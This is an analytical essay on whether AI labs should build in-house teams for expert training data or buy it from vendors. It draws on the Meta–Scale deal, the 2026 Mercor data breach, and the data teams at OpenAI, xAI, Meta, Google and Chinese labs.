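Anthropic already faces a similar choice with computing. It spent $9.9 billion in the third quarter, including $5 billion on short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than multi-year contracts for the same capacity. It blamed those commitments for most of its $567 million operating loss. It is now locking in cheaper long-term capacity, and its total commitments have reached $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due within a year.

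Anthropic has less reason to take on a fixed cost for experts, even to escape the vendors' mark-up, than to commit to computing for years. The same chip can train a model on tax tasks this month and pharmacy tasks the next, so a lab can be confident that it will need computing of some kind. It has much less reason to be confident that it will need tax accountants, who can't switch to pharmacy tasks.

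A fall in demand hurts a lab more if it employs experts than if it contracts with them directly. If it uses contractors and its need for outside work drops from $500 million to $150 million, it only has to keep paying its permanent team, and its $60 million saving becomes a $10 million loss. If it employs the experts and has committed $335 million to their pay, a drop of only 30% leaves it paying about $100 million to people with nothing to do.

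Erdil and colleagues expected this balance to change, with labs coming to rely more on full-time specialists who spend months on individual tasks and less on large numbers of contractors. Mechanize would benefit, since it was hiring software engineers to build such tasks. If this prediction is right, experts will have steadier work, and vendors will lose some of the flexibility that labs now pay them for.

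### Buying a vendor or building a team

Suppose a lab takes a year to build its team and saves nothing in that time, while spending $40 million on the permanent staff. If it then saves $60 million a year, it recovers the $40 million in about eight months.

Buying a vendor is faster but costs much more. AfterQuery raised $30 million at a valuation of $300 million when its run rate had passed $100 million. At that price, a lab that spent $500 million a year on data would need five years of savings to recover its money. AfterQuery would also have to do about five times as much work to meet the lab's needs. At least $50 million of its recurring revenue comes from Chinese labs, which would be unlikely to keep buying from a company owned by an American competitor.

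The largest vendors cost too much for the savings alone to justify buying them. At Mercor's valuation of $20 billion, savings of $60 million a year would take more than 300 years to cover the purchase. The buyer would also get Mercor's other business, but much of that comes from rival labs, which might leave as Scale's customers did after Meta bought a stake in Scale. A lab might still buy a large vendor to get its staff or to keep it from a competitor.

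Anthropic could afford any of these. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Saving $60 million is a weak reason for a company with that much money to take on a new business. Willdepue suggests that labs use their high valuations to buy datasets or whole companies. A lab that paid in its own shares would not have to spend the cash it needs for computing.

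Smaller labs need the money more but may spend too little on data to save any. MiniMax spent $86 million on everything apart from computing and staff in the first nine months of 2025, and data can only have been part of that. It could not have justified a $40 million team. But a team costing $5 million a year would break even at $25 million of spending if its overhead and its vendors' margins matched those in the example. A smaller lab that wants only one kind of data and needs it all year could reach that level.

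## Whether labs can trust vendors with their secrets

Doing the work in-house saves a lab too little money to justify the trouble, but secrecy could justify it. According to Reuters' *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025), Brendan Foody of Mercor thought many labs wanted their own data labellers to keep their data secure. Mercor also sells software for recruiting labellers, so Foody stood to gain whether labs used vendors or hired their own. Labs' responses to Meta buying nearly half of Scale AI in June 2025, and to hackers stealing a large amount of data from Mercor in March 2026, show what they do when they have cause to worry.

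### What a vendor sees

Reuters reported that customers often gave Scale proprietary data and prototype products. A vendor needs some of this because it can't write tasks that are hard for a model without knowing what the model gets wrong. The table shows what a lab might reveal by ordering tax data.

| What the vendor sees | In a tax project | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| The order | 1,000 tasks on partnerships, due in March | The lab plans to train on tax work in the spring |
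| Answers from an unreleased model | A return that puts income in the wrong state | How good the next model is and where it fails |
| Rubrics | 30 weighted criteria | What the lab rewards in an answer |
| Trial results | The share of tasks the model passes each week | How fast the model is improving |

A vendor doesn't need a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) or the lab's training code, so stealing from a vendor doesn't let anyone copy the model itself.

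ajing, a blogger who collected public reports on the files stolen from Mercor, describes what the company held. It had answers from three versions of Apple's unreleased models. In a project for Anthropic, people compared Claude with OpenAI's GPT-4 and explained their preferences. Amazon had experts judge its models' step-by-step reasoning as well as the final answers. ajing relied on other people's accounts of the files, so some details may be wrong, but they fit what Reuters reported about Scale.

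Some of the stolen material goes out of date quickly. The Anthropic project used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and a list of that model's weaknesses would be of little use to a rival now. Rubrics last longer, because they record what a lab has learned about scoring a kind of work. The stolen files reportedly included more than a dozen dated copies of one rubric, from August 2025 to January 2026, so the thief would have most of the months of corrections that ajing argues are missing from a single version.

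Private test sets lose the most value in a leak, because another company can train on the answers and get scores that don't reflect its model's ability. The lab can pay for new tests, but it can no longer compare new models with old ones on the same tasks.

Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, said the Mercor leak had made "billions and billions of value" available to China. That seems high if Tan meant the cost of the data. At $700 a task, $1 billion would buy about 1.4 million tasks. ajing counts 1,055 files of training and evaluation material, so the files would have to average more than 1,300 distinct tasks each. Tan may also have been including the methods, which are much harder to price.

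### Google and OpenAI leave Scale

Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, whose other customers included most of Meta's competitors. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its AI work. Five people told Reuters that these competitors feared Meta would learn their research priorities and plans through Scale.

Google, Scale's largest customer, spent about $150 million there in 2024, or 17% of Scale's $870 million in revenue, and planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. When news of Meta's deal with Scale broke, Google set out to end all its key contracts with Scale and talked to several of Scale's rivals that week about taking over the work. Two sources said the contracts would let Google leave quickly. Google had been looking for more suppliers for over a year, so the deal sped up a change that had already begun. Microsoft was also pulling back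 from Scale, and one source said xAI wanted to leave.

OpenAI's reasons for leaving Scale are less clear. Just after the deal, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said OpenAI would remain a customer because it did not want to freeze out suppliers whenever one was acquired. Days later OpenAI confirmed it was ending the work, as Metz (2025) reported in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*. A spokesperson said OpenAI had begun to wind it down before the deal because it needed more expertise than Scale could provide, and that Scale had supplied only a small part of its data. Reuters' sources also said OpenAI had pulled back months earlier. On that evidence, fear of Meta was at most a secondary reason.

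Google and OpenAI both turned to other vendors. A person familiar with OpenAI's arrangements told Metz that the company relied increasingly on newer suppliers such as Mercor. No account of the departures describes either company hiring the experts itself in response.

Rival vendors claimed large gains from customers leaving Scale, but too little money was leaving to support every claim. Manu Sharma, who runs Labelbox, expected "hundreds of millions of new revenue" from former Scale customers by the end of the year, and Garrett Lord said demand for Handshake's experts had "tripled overnight". Google had about half a year left of its $200 million annual budget for Scale, and OpenAI had been spending far less than Google. Sacra estimates that Mercor's run rate grew from $34.6 million at the end of 2024 to $760 million a year later. Even a full year of Google's budget would account for only about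 a quarter of that increase, so most of Mercor's growth must have come from new spending.

### Scale after the deal

Scale insisted nothing had changed for its customers. "We're still an independent company, we're not captive to Meta," said Dennis Cinelli, its chief financial officer, in CNBC's *Scale AI’s life after Meta deal has been rocky*. Scale also said that Meta had no voting power and that the two companies had not combined any products. Cinelli said Scale still worked with all the major labs but declined to name them. In November 2025, Scale's website listed Meta as a customer, but not OpenAI, Google or xAI.

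Scale cut 200 full-time employees in July, about 14% of its staff, and stopped working with 500 contractors. By November it was hiring for 200 new roles. It had $1 billion in the bank, so it could afford to lose some customers while it changed direction.

Jason Droege, Wang's successor, moved investment away from data and towards AI applications for large companies and governments. According to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026), customers include Ernst & Young, Paramount and Cisco. Scale told Forbes that its revenue was just under $1 billion in 2025, about 15% more than in 2024. That growth is uncertain, because a Scale spokesperson had earlier told CNBC that 2024 revenue was also close to $1 billion.

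Scale's total revenue could have grown without its data business recovering. A $130 million rise in applications revenue from 2024 to 2025 would account for the entire increase. Cinelli said applications revenue doubled between the first and second halves of 2025, and that data revenue had risen every month since the deal. Both statements could be true if data revenue dropped sharply in June and then grew from a lower level. Scale hasn't published the monthly figures that would show whether this happened.

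### What Meta bought

In its deal with Scale, Meta mainly bought people. Forbes reported that Wang took roughly ten Scale employees with him to Meta, while more than a thousand stayed at Scale under Droege. Meta got no voting rights in Scale, and it kept buying data from Mercor until the breach. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Meta was drafting its own engineers to label data, which would be odd if it had acquired a working data operation a year earlier.

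The price also suggests that Meta paid for more than a share of Scale's profits. Scale was worth $13.8 billion at its previous funding round, and 49% of that is about $6.8 billion. Meta paid $7.5 billion more than that. Some of the difference may reflect growth since that round, but Meta also badly wanted Wang after its Llama 4 models disappointed people that April.

Scale's assurances about votes and products could not remove its customers' worry, because Wang, its former chief executive, knew a great deal about what they had been ordering, and keeping files separate would not change that.

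### The breach at Mercor

On 19 March 2026, hackers compromised Trivy, a tool that checks software for security flaws. They used credentials stolen in that attack to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM, a free package that many companies use to build AI tools. ajing writes that those versions were online for about 40 minutes on 24 March, long enough for one to reach Mercor's systems. Mercor confirmed that the LiteLLM attack had affected it, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026).

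The hackers took an estimated four terabytes from Mercor, Lazarus (2026) reported in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed responsibility and offered the files for sale on Telegram. By ajing's count, about three terabytes were stored files such as recorded interviews, identity documents and pictures of contractors' screens. Most of the rest was Mercor's source code. The labs' material took up much less space, but Lazarus reported that it revealed how Anthropic labels safety data and how Meta sets up reinforcement learning.

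The Mercor breach exposed contractors' Social Security numbers, passport scans and facial data, which, unlike a lab's rubrics, can't be replaced. A class action followed in California in April, and The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) put the number of people affected at more than 40,000. Paying each of them $500 would cost Mercor about $20 million, or about 3% of its revenue for the first half of the year, far less than it would lose if one large lab left.

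Meta indefinitely suspended all its work with Mercor after a data breach, two people told WIRED (*Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach*, 2026). Other large labs were also reconsidering theirs. OpenAI investigated whether its datasets had leaked but kept its projects going, according to Benzinga. Anthropic also investigated, The Next Web reported.

Foody told Lazarus in July that "every frontier lab has expanded their relationship with us" since the breach. Foody also said that Mercor's customers included all of the Magnificent Seven, a group of large American technology companies, except Tesla. Meta belongs to that group, but in the same month Dina wrote that Mercor had lost Meta's business because of the breach, and 茄子 wrote that Meta had not resumed work. Foody may not have counted Meta as a frontier lab, or may have counted it as a customer because it still had a contract. In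 November 虎嗅 still mentioned the pause and gave no sign that it had ended, and no report since has described Meta returning.

It is also unknown where Meta's work went. Within about two months of the pause, Meta started drafting engineers to label data, so some of the work may have moved in-house, but it could instead have gone to Meta's other suppliers.

Mercor's run rate doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in the four months before July, according to Foody, so new orders far outweighed whatever Meta had been spending. In November investors valued the company at $20 billion, twice its valuation before the breach. These figures make a general retreat from Mercor very unlikely, though the company might have grown faster without the breach.

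### Why the breach drove away fewer customers

As long as Meta owned 49% of Scale, Scale's customers might reveal something to a competitor with each new order, and they could end that risk by leaving. Mercor's customers had already lost whatever the hackers took. Switching vendors could only protect them against another breach, and they had no particular reason to think the next vendor's security would be better.

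Leaving Mercor was also harder than leaving Scale. Lazarus suggested that the labs may have stayed loyal only because no other vendor could supply them at that scale. Google could move its Scale work in 2025 because several vendors, including Mercor, were eager for it. By 2026 Mercor was one of the largest suppliers of experts, and a lab in the middle of a project would have lost weeks finding new ones.

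The two cases are also hard to compare because OpenAI and Google were already moving away from Scale before Meta's purchase, while labs were buying more from Mercor before the breach. Customers seem to have used the events mostly to speed up what they were already doing. Meta is the main exception, and it had reason to be especially careful because reporters had named its reinforcement learning methods among the leaked material.

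### Splitting the work and hiding the customer

A lab can limit what any one vendor knows by dividing its orders. A vendor that writes only pharmacy questions won't find out that the lab has also ordered tax and law tasks. However, splitting the work raises the chance that something leaks. If each vendor has a 5% chance of a serious breach in a year, a lab with one vendor has a 5% chance of losing everything. With four vendors whose breaches are unrelated, it has a 19% chance that at least one leaks, but would usually lose only a quarter of the material. The same amount of material leaks on average, so splitting helps only if a quarter of the secrets is worth much less than a quarter of the value of the whole. That is probably true of a lab's overall plans, but not of individual tasks.

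One attack could also breach several vendors. ajing reports that about 36% of cloud systems contain LiteLLM. If four vendors each had an independent 36% chance of using it, the chance that at least two did would be about 45%, and one poisoned update could reach all of them. Small environment start-ups may also have less to spend on security than Mercor.

Hiding the lab's name from contractors is cheaper. Managers on Katya's project referred only to "the client", according to 凤凰网's feature. A contractor who doesn't know whose model it is can't tell a journalist or a competitor. But the instructions can reveal the customer. One set of rubrics in the Mercor files forbade the use of any language model except ChatGPT, so most contractors could have quickly guessed the customer. The vendor also needs the customer's name for billing, and several of Mercor's workspaces had customers' names in their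 titles. Anonymity therefore does very little against hackers who reach the vendor's own files.

### Keeping the work on the lab's own software

Contractors for OpenAI do their tasks in Feather, OpenAI's private platform, so in principle the vendor only needs to know who worked and for how long. OpenAI can also see what each contractor opens and cut off access when a project ends.

This protection was incomplete at Mercor, which still held records of OpenAI's tasks and of the models that checked them, according to ajing. Vendors also monitor contractors' computers to verify their hours. Katya had to agree to install monitoring software before starting, and the stolen files included screenshots of contractors' desktops. A screenshot of someone working in Feather could copy a secret task into the vendor's storage. To prevent this, a lab would have to forbid screenshots during its projects and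 find another way to check the hours it was paying for.

A lab can also require vendors to delete finished work. Some of the rubrics in the Mercor files dated from August 2025, seven months before the theft. If Mercor had deleted copies after 90 days, any from before late December would have been gone. A vendor may want to keep old work to train reviewers or make new products, so the lab may have to pay for deletion or check that it happens.

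Labs will find it hardest to withhold how their unreleased model performs, because the vendor needs to know this to set the difficulty of its tasks. Tasks tested only on public models may be too easy by the time the lab trains on them. The lab could run each task on its own model and tell the vendor only whether it was hard enough. The vendor would still learn roughly how good the model was, but it would not have the model's answers.

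### Contracts with vendors that serve rivals

Labs already pay a premium for exclusive rights, which keep a vendor from reselling a lab's tasks to rival labs. 虎嗅 lists exclusive buyouts among the practices that have appeared as competition for data has grown. A lab may also want a promise that no rival can buy up all of a vendor's capacity, since it could otherwise lose its supplier when it most needs one. Large customers have the leverage to ask for this. Mercor, for example, depends on model makers, a risk that Hornstein stressed in *Venture's AI Fever Goes Nuclear*, and this gives its biggest customers considerable influence over its terms.

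Exclusive rights protect the data a vendor delivers more easily than what its staff learn by making it. After a year of writing tax rubrics for one lab, a vendor's accountants and managers know what works, and they use that knowledge on the next lab's project. This was one of the issues in the December dispute over Mercor's Chinese customers. According to RB.RU, critics accused Mercor of selling OpenAI's and Anthropic's data to China, and Foody denied helping anyone copy the labs' models. A vendor could obey every contract and still help a rival lab catch up. A lab could ask for separate teams, or bar people who worked on its projects from doing similar work for a rival for six months, but experts would expect to be paid for turning work down.

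A change-of-ownership clause would cover cases like Scale's. If a rival bought a stake in the vendor, the lab could end its contracts at once and demand that the vendor delete the lab's data. The lab could also require the vendor to keep senior staff who are leaving to join the rival off the lab's projects in their final weeks, though they would still know what they had already learned.

### Keeping the most sensitive work inside

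Moving work in-house removes the vendor's copy of the data, but the lab still has to show its tasks to the people who do them. If it needs 10,000 accountants, pharmacists and lawyers, that many people will see the tasks whoever does the recruiting. The main gain is that the lab's data is no longer stored with material from half a dozen other labs at a shared vendor, where hackers can get far more than they could from one lab's files.

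Labs can leak sensitive data too. In June 2026 Meta paused a programme that tracked its employees' work to train AI, because the programme had exposed such data to the whole company, as Washenko (2026) reported in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*.

A lab can estimate roughly what extra secrecy is worth. Suppose it spends $100 million a year with vendors, a serious leak would cost it $500 million in lost advantage, and the yearly chance of a leak is 5% with vendors and 2% in-house. Moving all the work in-house would reduce expected losses by $15 million a year. The lab would also save the vendors' $33 million margin, but it would pay $13 million in overheads and $40 million for a team. The work would therefore cost $20 million more than buying it, leaving the lab $5 million a year worse off after counting the lower leak risk.

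Suppose a tenth of the work accounts for half of the possible damage. That tenth could be the private tests, the safety data and the tasks that use an unreleased model. A team costing $5 million a year could do it in-house. This would save $2 million in vendors' margins and avoid $7.5 million of expected losses, leaving the lab $4.5 million better off. At the smaller leak cost assumed here, it makes sense for the lab to do the most sensitive tenth itself and buy the rest. The probabilities are guesses, and a lab that put the cost of a leak at several billion dollars would bring much more of the work in-house.

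## How labs' own data teams have worked out

Several labs already do part of this work themselves. xAI has gone furthest, with about 1,500 people on its data team before it made cuts in September 2025. No lab has published what its team costs or how its data compares with a vendor's, so most of the evidence comes from job listings, leaked documents and reports of layoffs.

### OpenAI's central team

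OpenAI's central data team manages its data purchases, and Kourabi and Patel expected the company to build a team that produces data as well. Kohli (2026), in *Why Human Data Is the New Competitive Advantage in AI*, writes that OpenAI is now building one, but gives no headcount or budget and again follows Kourabi and Patel closely. The team may well be growing, but no figure for its size is public.

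According to Kohli, OpenAI pools data from ChatGPT Agent, its coding tools and its consumer products, then uses it in mid-training, a stage between learning from bulk text and post-training. No vendor could do this, because each one sees only its own orders. OpenAI also has a strong reason to control the later stages of training. Kohli says it built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so their improvements came from what OpenAI did afterwards.

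Outside workers still do most of the labour. Cox reported that more than ten thousand contractors worked on OpenAI's projects. If each worked ten hours a week, together they would do as much work as 2,500 full-time employees, far more than xAI had before its cuts.

OpenAI also replaced Scale with other vendors rather than its own staff, although it had time to bring the work in-house. It had been winding down its work with Scale for six to 12 months before Meta's deal, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Winds Down Involvement With Scale AI*.

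OpenAI gives some sensitive work to contractors. On a project called Lily, hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, which can include personal information, Cox reported. They rate the answers and check, for example, that the model doesn't flatter users or present itself as human. Customers' private conversations are an obvious candidate for work to keep in-house, so secrecy alone doesn't seem to decide what a lab outsources.

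### Project Mercury

In October 2025 OpenAI seemed to have cut out vendors altogether. In *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload*, El Chmouri (2025) reported that more than 100 former investment bankers were earning $150 an hour on a confidential project called Mercury. The bankers had worked at firms including JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and KKR, and some current MBA students at Harvard and MIT also took part. The Deep View said OpenAI was sidestepping the data-labelling industry and quoted a software executive, Chris Sorensen, who saw "a shift toward vertical integration in data annotation".

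OpenAI did not hire the bankers directly. Its spokesperson said its experts are "recruited, managed and compensated by third party suppliers", according to El Chmouri. Mercury is therefore an example of a lab buying expert work from vendors, although people have cited it as proof that a lab can hire experts without one.

To apply, the bankers answered an AI chatbot's questions about their CVs for about 20 minutes, then took a test on financial statements, and finally built a financial model. Mercor also starts with a 20-minute AI interview, so it may have been the supplier, but El Chmouri doesn't name one.

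Each banker was expected to deliver one financial model a week, on deals such as restructurings and stock market listings. The banker wrote a request in simple terms, then built the model in Excel, following the industry's conventions down to margin widths and italicized percentages. A reviewer sent back corrections before the work went into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI also gave the bankers, who were on a supplier's payroll, early access to the AI it was developing.

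OpenAI would have saved little by hiring the bankers itself. Suppose each model took ten hours. A hundred bankers would earn $150,000 a week, and a vendor that kept a third of the bill would charge $225,000. The vendor's share would be $3.9 million a year, which is less than the cost of a permanent team at $5 million a year, even before recruiting expenses. Hiring directly would be worthwhile only if the same team ran many projects like Mercury.

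### xAI's employed tutors

xAI took the opposite approach and put the people who write and check its training data, whom it calls tutors, on its own payroll. In September 2025 they were its largest team. On the evening of Friday 12 September, xAI emailed staff to say that it was shrinking its team of general tutors, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*. At least 500 people lost their jobs, a third of the data team.

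xAI had just made its staff take skills tests that were supposed to determine their future roles, according to The Decoder's *xAI cuts 500 jobs*. The people it dismissed lost access to its systems immediately, but xAI agreed to pay them until their contracts ended, or until 30 November at the latest. That is about 11 weeks. If they earned $35 an hour for a 40-hour week, which is a guess, xAI paid up to $7.7 million for work it did not receive. A lab that ended a vendor's project would usually owe nothing for those weeks.

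xAI's layoffs are better evidence about staffing than about quality. The company wanted different people and kept hiring tutors with specialised knowledge of subjects such as medicine and finance, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. It planned to increase its number of specialists tenfold. No starting number has come to light, so it is hard to say whether xAI came close.

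By March 2026 xAI was advertising for bankers, portfolio managers, traders and credit analysts to join its data teams. They would teach Grok to reason about subjects such as distressed investing and collateralised loan obligations (bundles of company loans sold to investors), according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026). OpenAI was buying similar expertise through suppliers, so the costs of the two approaches can be roughly compared.

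xAI's January listing for accountants offered up to $100 an hour. If payroll tax and benefits add a quarter, an accountant at that rate costs xAI $125 for every paid hour. A Mercury banker paid $150 an hour costs OpenAI $225 if the vendor keeps a third. The employee is therefore cheaper if xAI has useful work for more than 56% of the hours it pays for. Some of the gap comes from the lower pay, which people may accept in return for steady hours and benefits. A lab could easily reach 56% if it wants financial work all year, but not if it wants a few hundred financial models and then moves on to pharmacy.

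### After SpaceX bought xAI

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. On 3 June, xAI paused its hiring of specialist tutors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026). It had spent the first months of the year recruiting accountants, scientists and comedians, the last to improve Grok's humour. A few days later Jack Garabedian, an engineer from SpaceX's Starlink satellite business, took over the data team from Diego Pasini, a college-aged engineer. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) described the team as "hundreds of experts". The team had about 1,000 people after the cuts in 2025, so it may have shrunk further, though the description may leave out people who aren't experts.

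xAI can't have saved much money by pausing. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, reports $2.38 billion of research and development spending in the AI business in the first quarter of 2026. That was $1.47 billion more than a year earlier. Chips that lose value as they age accounted for $908 million of the rise, cloud computing and data centres for $301 million, and employees' pay for $262 million. The pay figure covers everyone in the unit's research and development, with no separate line for tutors. A thousand tutors on $70 an hour would cost about $36 million a quarter, or 1.5% of the total.

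The reason for the pause therefore matters more than the saving. xAI may already have had enough people in the subjects it cared about, or the new managers may have wanted to review the team before adding to it. A switch to vendors would be more significant, because the one large lab that employs its tutors would then have stopped doing so. There is no sign of a switch so far. In August, xAI advertised for a data manager in Palo Alto at $100,000 to $186,000 a year plus shares (*Human Data Manager*, 2026), which it would be unlikely to do if it were closing its data operation.

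xAI's new owner also prefers making things to buying them. SpaceX describes its "extreme vertical integration" as a strength and says it makes about 80% of its Starship rocket in-house. It applies the same idea to AI, where it owns the data centres and the social network X, whose users publish about 350 million posts a day. Its passage on vertical integration does not mention tutors. Still, a company with this outlook is more likely than most to employ its own experts even when a vendor would be cheaper, so xAI's choice is weak evidence of what other labs will do.

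In August 2026 Musk told SpaceX's staff that Grok would also train on the "sum total" of the company's information, including their own work (Hong, 2026, *‘It will inherit your thoughts’*). SpaceX had not explained in detail which information it would use or how it would handle employees' data. Grok could learn things about rockets and satellites from its engineers' files that no vendor could obtain legally, and SpaceX has already paid for the work, but the files would be of little use for training Grok on tax returns or prescriptions.

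### Meta's own staff

Meta, too, has turned to its existing employees. In April 2026, ten months after it bought its stake in Scale, it introduced the Model Capability Initiative. The programme recorded employees' mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and screens, Hong reported. Meta wanted to use the recordings to teach AI agents how people navigate a computer and carry out tasks at work. It said it had safeguards in place and would not use the recordings in performance reviews. About 1,600 employees signed a petition against the programme anyway. Meta paused the programme in June after it exposed sensitive data to the whole company.

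Recordings like these are cheap because Meta already pays the people it records, but they are only raw material. They show which menu someone opened, but not what the person was asked to do or whether the result was good. Meta would have to add the request, the rubric and the reviewed answer, which for most office work means paying someone with the right expertise.

By June Meta was also drafting engineers to label data, which is expensive. If an engineer costs Meta $400,000 a year, each hour costs about $190, more than the $150 a vendor might charge for an hour of an accountant's time. The engineers' skills may justify the expense for difficult coding tasks, but not for general labelling.

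Meta's employees could organise against the recording because they knew who was doing it and had colleagues to organise with. Katya, who worked on a Mercor project for an unnamed client, had no such opportunity. A lab that brings data work in-house has to persuade its own staff, and Meta's experience suggests this can be hard even when the work takes them no extra time.

### Google's raters

Google uses outside contractors, such as the engineering company GlobalLogic, to rate the answers of its AI products. The contractors recruit, pay and manage the raters, who follow Google's guidelines. A lab has the most reason to employ people like these, who apply its guidelines all year, but perhaps Google cares more about keeping its distance from the workforce.

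Google has been quick to drop suppliers, including Appen and Scale. It is not known how many raters it employs itself.

Its main in-house advantage is still the data from its own products. Kohli also expects that data to be hard to use, because teams that have always worked separately would have to cooperate.

### Chinese labs

ByteDance and Alibaba keep their annotation teams because local suppliers' data was not good enough. Even with these teams, researchers at Chinese labs reportedly spend much of their time building training environments by hand. Neither ByteDance nor Alibaba has published how many annotators it has or what it pays them.

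Quality was therefore a reason for Chinese labs to bring work in-house, but only because the outside products were poor. The labs seem willing to buy good products, as Alibaba appears to have done with Mercor's environments.

An in-house team may also pay for itself sooner in China, where staff cost less. The six largest labs there reportedly spend an average of about $83 million each with American vendors. In the earlier example, a team costing $40 million a year breaks even at $200 million of vendor spending, but a team costing $10 million would break even at $50 million. In-house work also takes researchers' time, however, which doesn't appear in the data budget. A researcher who spends two days a week building environments has 40% less time for research.

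### Complaints about quality

The most direct account of labs' own teams falling short comes from Jemma White, who says some labs come to Prolific when their in-house annotators haven't got the right answer. But Prolific sells the alternative, and White is more likely to hear from labs that are disappointed with their own teams than from labs that are satisfied. Other labs come only because their own pool lacks a particular group of people, which doesn't mean its work is poor.

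xAI's skills tests are the nearest thing to independent support for White. xAI tested its tutors and then dismissed a third of the team, so it evidently thought many of them were wrong for the work it wanted next. But it replaced them with other employees, not with a vendor. ByteDance and Alibaba had the opposite experience from White's customers, since outside suppliers let them down. Taken together, these cases suggest that quality depends more on who does the work and who checks it than on which company pays them.

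A lab could test whether its own team or a vendor gives better value by ordering the same tasks from both, training a copy of a small model on each set and comparing the results. Chinese labs already do something similar to judge their suppliers. The lab would have to count the computing wasted on faulty tasks as well as the price of the work.

### What has moved inside

The table sets out what is known about each lab, including Anthropic.

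| Lab | Kept inside | Bought | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Purchasing, the Feather platform and the pooling of data from its products. Size of team unknown | Expert work through vendors, including Mercury and Stagecraft, and environments | Own team reportedly growing, but OpenAI still buys on a very large scale |
| xAI | Tutors on its payroll: about 1,500 before September 2025, about 1,000 after the cuts and "hundreds of experts" in June 2026 | Unknown | From generalists to specialists, then a pause in hiring |
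| Meta | Labelling by its engineers. Recordings of staff at work, paused in June 2026 | Expert work from Mercor until the spring of 2026. Present suppliers unclear | Towards its own staff, with setbacks |
| Google | Data from its own products, though how much it trains on is unknown. Number of staff raters unknown | Ratings through contractors such as GlobalLogic, expert data and environments | Frequent changes of supplier. No clear move inside |
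| ByteDance and Alibaba | Annotation teams and environments built by researchers. Sizes unknown | Environments from Mercor, in Alibaba's case. ByteDance's purchases unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic | Planning of data collection and some environments. Size of team unknown | Environments from more than a dozen companies | Unknown |

American labs have mostly started by taking over the planning. OpenAI and Anthropic both have staff who decide what data to collect and manage the suppliers. Software came next, with OpenAI and xAI each building a platform where people do the tasks. A lab can take both steps without recruiting specialists such as pharmacists, and both are useful whatever subject it trains on next. Labs have also begun to collect data that vendors can't offer, from their own employees and products.

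Recruiting and paying large numbers of experts is the part of the work that labs have brought in-house least. Only xAI is known to have done it on a large scale, and it cut a third of its team within one year and paused hiring in the next. Sacra's prediction that labs would take over the simplest work first does not fit this record well. xAI employed people for simple labelling, but those were the first people it dismissed, and Google still leaves routine rating to contractors.

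Labs are taking over the planning and software that managed services include in their price, so vendors that run whole projects have more to lose than vendors that rent out experts by the hour. If labs go further, they will probably hire people whose work they need year-round, such as reviewers and specialists in coding, finance and other subjects they always train on. xAI's remaining experts are the closest existing example.
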